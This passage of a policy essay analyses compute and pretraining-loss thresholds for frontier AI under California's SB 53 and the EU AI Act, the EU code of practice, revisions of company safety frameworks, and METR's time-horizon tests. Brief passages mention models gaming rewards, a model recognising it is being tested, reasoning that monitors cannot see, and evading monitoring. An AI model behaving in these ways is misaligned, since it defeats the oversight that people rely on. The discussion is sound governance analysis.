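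Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that Anthropic has some. Its revenue is also far above the $500 million at which California's strictest rules start. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a model applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model below the threshold without a report, even if that model advanced the frontier. The law would not apply at all to a company that kept every model below 10²⁶, however large its revenue.

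It is unclear how far the most dangerous capabilities have moved below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic hasn't published figures for individual models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, though, a threefold gain takes only about seven months.

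Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the disclosure, reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even without slowing its research. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. That suggests counting all the compute a company uses for AI research in a year instead of the operations used for one model. Such a count would be harder to keep artificially low, but a regulator could use it only to decide which companies to watch, not to identify dangerous models.

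### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they were only meant to select models for closer examination. A threshold can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still be useful, as long as somebody examines the models it selects and can adjust it. Thresholds also let developers predict whether a law will apply to them, which they can't do if the law depends on tests of a finished model.

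The EU Act comes closer to this description than the state laws do. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The Commission can also amend the threshold by delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Maldonado points out that the Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend it. If an amendment took nine months, efficiency would improve about fourfold in the meantime.

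An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators removed that power and instead told the state's technology department to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. If the Legislature acted on the first recommendations that year and a new threshold applied from January 2028, the old threshold, which the White House chose in 2023, would be more than four years old. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would have improved more than a thousandfold over that time.

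The EU and California also have to decide whether a compute threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models or any model above a fixed level of danger. No single number can do both, because the first kind of threshold should probably rise over time and the second should fall. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that matches the best of 2023 no longer qualifies, although it can do as much harm as it could then. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require further legislation.

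The simplest change would be to lower the threshold. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, according to 机器之心. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. Sacks also said that leading models were at roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that many leading models are much closer to the threshold than Sacks said. A revenue test like California's would also protect most small developers. A stronger objection is that a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

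Maldonado would rather have Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. The definition would then be based on what lawmakers care about. But developers would not know whether the law covered a model until they had trained it, and the tests would need replacing as models became too capable for them or learned to recognise them. Companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies and face the same difficulties.

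### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure between the two. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every p is one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 in this example.

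Pachocki argues that companies should use this measure to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Under a proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a "common limit", based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

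A threshold based on a model's loss avoids the main fault of compute thresholds, which is that better algorithms can reach the same performance with less compute. If the threshold is a loss of 0.70, a model that reaches it with a tenth of the operations still meets the threshold. Loss also saturates more slowly than ordinary capability tests, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

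There may be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the new rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. This projection is based on less than a year of data, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that the sudden change is partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small.

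### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons not to rely on it as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. 机器之心 gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
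| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A compute threshold like California's at least counts the operations in that stage, so each measure captures something the other misses.

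The second reason is that companies could manipulate loss without hurting sales. To stay within a limit, a developer could make its model look worse at predicting text by changing how it finishes pretraining, adding a second training goal or using test text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the final product, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Making a finished model do worse on capability tests is riskier, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about what the model can do.

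Even honest companies would report different losses per token for equally good models, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports 0.90 per token. The other uses 1,300 shorter tokens and reports 0.69, which is already in the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common per-token limit would constrain Anthropic sooner. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this particular problem, provided everyone used the same test text.

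The third reason is that companies that couldn't improve pretraining under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means available. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan admits that this is weak evidence, because the strongest model was also the most likely to realise it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can't monitor it.

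Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements: capability after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Using several measurements makes manipulation harder, but they are more difficult to write into a law because someone has to decide what happens when they conflict.

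All of these measures depend on figures the company produces. California's regulators had no public figure showing that most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold until Anthropic chose to disclose it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees, including access to unreleased models.

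## Frontier AI codes and company safety frameworks

A threshold, whether based on operations or loss, only determines which models a law covers. Most of the detail about what developers must then do is in a European code of practice and companies' own safety frameworks. These texts are much easier to change than an ISO standard. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions of its framework in under three years.

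### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, but it doesn't explain how. With no harmonised standards for these models, independent experts wrote a code in about nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains ten commitments.

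Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta isn't on the list. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

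| Commitment | Dominant style | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Process | Write a safety framework, follow it and reassess it at least every 12 months |
| 2. Identifying risks | Process | Search for risks, always including four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| 3. Analysing risks | Process | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is |
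| 4. Accepting risks | Outcome | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria |
| 5. Safety measures | Outcome | Use safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them |
| 6. Security | Outcome, with named measures | Stop specified kinds of attacker from stealing the model |
| 7. Model reports | Argument | Justify to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | Process | Give named managers and committees responsibility for the risks, with enough resources |
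| 9. Incidents | Process | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 10. Records | Process | Keep documentation for at least ten years after release |

Commitment 4 is only loosely an outcome rule, because the company both sets the limit and measures its model against it. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It therefore has to keep adding tiers as its models improve, and the code doesn't need to be amended. But two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them.

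The security commitment is more precise. A company must protect its models against, at a minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who start with no access and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. An appendix names measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security and a check every six months on who has access. A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

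The definition of the attacker assumes a limit on what ten people with €1 million can do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. A small group with such a model is a much stronger attacker than the same group was in July 2025. The code also tells companies to consider other expected attackers, but its only numbers describe a group without such a model.

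Another clause exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker one. As downloadable models improve, more of the older closed models automatically become exempt.

### What "state of the art" requires

To comply with the code, companies must use "state-of-the-art" frameworks, tests and methods of estimating risk. The code defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A company can therefore fall out of compliance without changing anything if a better test appears. At least on paper, this keeps the code from continuing to permit outdated methods.

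But the code doesn't specify who decides what counts as state of the art. NIST's annex listed the approved ciphers, while a company following the code has to work out for itself which tests qualify. It must record its reasons in case the AI Office asks for them, but an official who disagrees has no list of approved tests to cite.

The definition is also partly circular. If developers all stopped using an expensive test, it would no longer be best practice, and the minimum could fall with it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft of the code with company documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Writing down what companies already said they did probably helped the experts finish quickly, but it also let companies influence the minimum. As a partial safeguard, "the forefront of relevant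 research" includes work by universities and governments, so the AI Office could cite a better test from outside the companies.

### How the code keeps up

A company must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason, such as a new way of developing models or a serious incident, to think the framework is no longer adequate. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month.

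These reports come close to safety arguments with expiry conditions. A company has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, and update the report if one of them occurs. It must also update the report if something undermines the validity of the tests, or if users get more computing power to run the model, an increase that compute thresholds don't count. When the company plans a significant change to a model already on the market, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

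The safety chapter sets no date for its revision. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code, particularly as standards emerge, but the Act gives no deadline. Officials can supplement the text with guidance in the meantime. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets Commitment 8 and includes a detailed checklist. Such guidance is a reasonable way to explain who should sit on a risk committee, but it wouldn't be enough to replace a definition that has become wrong, such as the description of the attacker.

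### How often companies have rewritten their frameworks

The code leaves much of the technical detail to each company's own framework, which specifies the capabilities that trigger each safeguard. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's online version history, which still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

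| Version | Effective date | Days since the last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First edition |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Looser on timing: routine checks every six months instead of three. Clearer on how to assess capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Stricter: a new threshold for models that could help a state build weapons of mass destruction |
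| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Looser: narrower security requirements at the third safety level |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Looser on when to stop development, stricter on disclosure and outside review |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Between them, versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for risk reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | |
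| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | |

The median interval between versions is about six weeks. If every version was fully up to date when it took effect, the earlier formula for uneven intervals gives an average age of 132 days for the text between the first version and the latest. Evenly spaced versions would have halved that. Both figures are far below the 5.5 years calculated for a standard with three years of drafting and five-year editions.

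OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks less often in the first two years. OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025, 16 months later. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and released new versions in February 2025, about nine months later, and in September 2025, about eight months after that.

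OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion and manipulation. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked models' ability to persuade people, along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In version 2, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies were watching much the same technology, so new evidence about models can't fully explain both decisions. Between the two decisions, the EU code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI signed the code. A shared code can therefore keep a duty in place after a company removes it from its own framework.

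### Keeping current or dropping commitments

On a favourable reading, these revisions are what a fast-moving field needs. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. One shortcoming, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, was that the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than the company expected. A committee would need years to correct a similar problem in an ISO standard.

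The new version also made some promises easier to check. It introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of old goals. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons safeguards, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. The date and the comparison make this goal much easier to judge than a promise to be state of the art. Anthropic recorded it as complete in October.

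On the unfavourable reading, a company that can rewrite its framework in six weeks can remove any commitment that becomes inconvenient. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is the clearest example. egoistai.pages.dev's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* notes that this version narrowed the security requirements for the company's third safety level by requiring less protection against some employees with access to the systems that run its models. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that level to a model for the first time.

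A larger change followed in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer included a promise to keep this commitment regardless of what competitors did. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and it has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence to less careful ones, but that was equally true in 2023, when stopping was still hypothetical.

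Timing can't settle which reading is right. People examine a requirement most closely just before they have to meet it, so they find its real mistakes at the same time as they learn how hard it is to meet. The card industry postponed its TLS deadline six months before it took effect, partly for good reasons. There is also some evidence against the most cynical view, that a company will always rewrite inconvenient rules. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, just before its stock market listing, when such a company would have had an obvious reason to rewrite it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. But Anthropic had already changed two of its thresholds that year, so we can't tell whether the old ones would have triggered earlier.

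California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not prevent such changes. A stronger rule would let companies tighten a commitment immediately but apply a looser one only to models whose training starts after the change. A company would then have to keep following a badly drafted requirement for one generation of models, which at the current pace might be less than a year, but that seems reasonable in exchange for a commitment that others can rely on.

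### When a threshold outlives its test

A company can lose the ability to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, even if the framework's wording stays the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

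METR, where they work, uses a measure called the time horizon. Testers record how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In a simple version of that curve, a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

P = h / (h + t)

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of 20, that each of three models would pass.

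| Length of the test tasks | Model with a 10-hour horizon | Model with a 40-hour horizon | Model with a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16.7 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| 8 hours | 11.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| 40 hours | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |

On two-hour tasks, a model at the threshold and one four times beyond it differ by less than one task in 20, so luck could easily hide the difference. On 40-hour tasks, they differ by six in 20.

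This is close to what happened to METR's tests. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even after METR expanded the set in January 2026, few tasks remained that the newest models failed. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons have lately been doubling roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so at that pace the interval spans nearly 15 months of progress.

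Longer tasks help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the same rate of progress, models would go from a 12-hour horizon to a 32-hour one in under six months. Keeping up would mean doubling the length of the tasks, and therefore the specialist hours and the cost, every four months, which would multiply the cost by eight every year. METR can save money by estimating how long people would take, but the results are then less certain.

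METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. So current models still fail some tests, but experts have to score those tests, and AI can't yet take over inventing better ones.

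A company whose test has stopped working can treat the threshold as crossed, build another test or rely on staff judgement. Relying on judgement takes the least effort, and the published threshold still looks as firm as before. Companies should therefore specify in their frameworks which of the three they will do. The safest default is to treat the threshold as crossed until a better test shows otherwise, although this will sometimes impose burdensome safeguards on a harmless model.

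### Remedies and what they cost

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that fixed standards for auditing AI can do harm. They expect a standard written today to be insufficient within a year, because models gain abilities nobody tested for and people connect them to new tools. In early 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT let models that had only produced text carry out plans with many steps, a risk no earlier audit had checked for. Fixed tests can also leak into training data, after which a high score means little. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards, as boards do in accounting, and would examine how companies build models as well as the finished product.

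Their case is strong for tests but weaker for practices. For example, the advice to limit what a hijacked model can do has lasted since 2023 and become more useful. A board might also be slow, because Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, governments and the public continuously involved. In the 27 cases compared earlier, bodies that needed agreement among outside members were usually years slower than those that could decide alone. A board that consulted everyone but decided alone would probably be faster, but it would also hold a lot of power, which would give companies more reason to try to influence its members.

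Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, propose instead dividing the work by how settled a subject is. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, mainly about standards for fairness and bias in language models, and concluded that international bodies should handle well-established "trailing-edge" issues, while partner organisations that work with regulators handle "leading-edge" technical ones. For frontier models, ISO could reasonably standardise incident reports or the encryption of stored models now, but not tests for loss of control. The evidence comes from a single subject, though the division also fits the histories of cloud computing and neural networks. The drawback is that the documents with the least legal force would cover the most dangerous capabilities until someone decides that the subject has settled.

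Stable goals and a technical annex that can be revised would suit the EU code well. The AI Office could publish a dated list of the tests that count as state of the art and update it every few months. The office would need staff who know the field as well as the companies do. Developers might train their models to pass the listed tests, or stop looking for better ones, so the list should set a minimum and some tests should stay secret.

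An expiry date forces a review even when nobody wants one. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in the code's six-month reporting period and eightfold in the 12 months between framework reviews. Shorter periods would track models better, but the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With a two-month limit, evaluators would spend about half their time renewing results for a single model, and they would probably start copying the last report.

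The code already uses revision triggered by events, which avoids needless renewals. But the company usually decides whether the event has happened. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. With that ability, officials could themselves declare that a triggering event had happened.

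Independent reviewers from outside the company can make the same judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on external review, and the EU code requires outside evaluators unless a new model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of outside review. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can see that something is missing and have to trust METR about the rest. A government reviewer could see the same evidence without publishing it, but the public would still have to trust that reviewer.

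Private standards could change faster than any of these. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that specialist bodies maintain detailed standards for AI agents, with frequent audits, and that insurers use the results when deciding whom to cover. Insurers set a good precedent in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They lose money when a standard misses a common cause of accidents, so they have a better incentive to revise it than most committees do. However, the proposal's lead author works for a company in this business, and Manheim and colleagues warn that industry-led standards lack credibility. The incentive is also weakest for the worst disasters. According to the proposal, ordinary insurance can't cover societal-scale risks such as loss of control, which will need government backstops or other special arrangements.
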